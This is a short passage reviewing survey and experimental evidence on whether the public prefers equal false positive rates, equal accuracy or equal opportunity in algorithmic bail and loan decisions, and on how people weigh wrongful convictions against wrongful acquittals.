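There is more survey evidence on which error people fear than on which error rate they would equalize between groups. Bastian reports in *Aversion to Error* that Americans regard wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions as equally serious, contrary to Blackstone. If so, the presumption of innocence is a weaker basis for public support of predictive equality than lawyers might expect.

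People may worry more about missed offenders than about false alarms. In an experiment in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), members of the public often predicted that someone would be rearrested even when they put the chance well below 50%. Someone who predicts rearrest at a 30% chance acts as if a missed rearrest were more than twice as bad as a false alarm. However, the participants' answers had no consequences for any defendant, and some participants may simply have meant that the person looked risky.

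Evidence about equality between groups is scarcer. In an online experiment, 502 people compared pairs of imperfect models for deciding bail, each of which treated racial groups equally in one respect and unequally in another. Overall, participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, though many chose equal accuracy. The experiment did not offer equal false negative rates as an option.

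In *Public Opinion on Fairness and Efficiency for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson asked 9,030 people to choose between decision-makers for pretrial release and for bank loans. The descriptions gave the false positive rates for white people and for minorities, and the overall rate of crime or default. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)*, which uses the same design, reports that respondents gave these figures about the same relative importance whether the decision-maker was a person or an algorithm. The descriptions did not give false negative rates for each group, so the study could not test whether people prefer predictive equality or equal opportunity.
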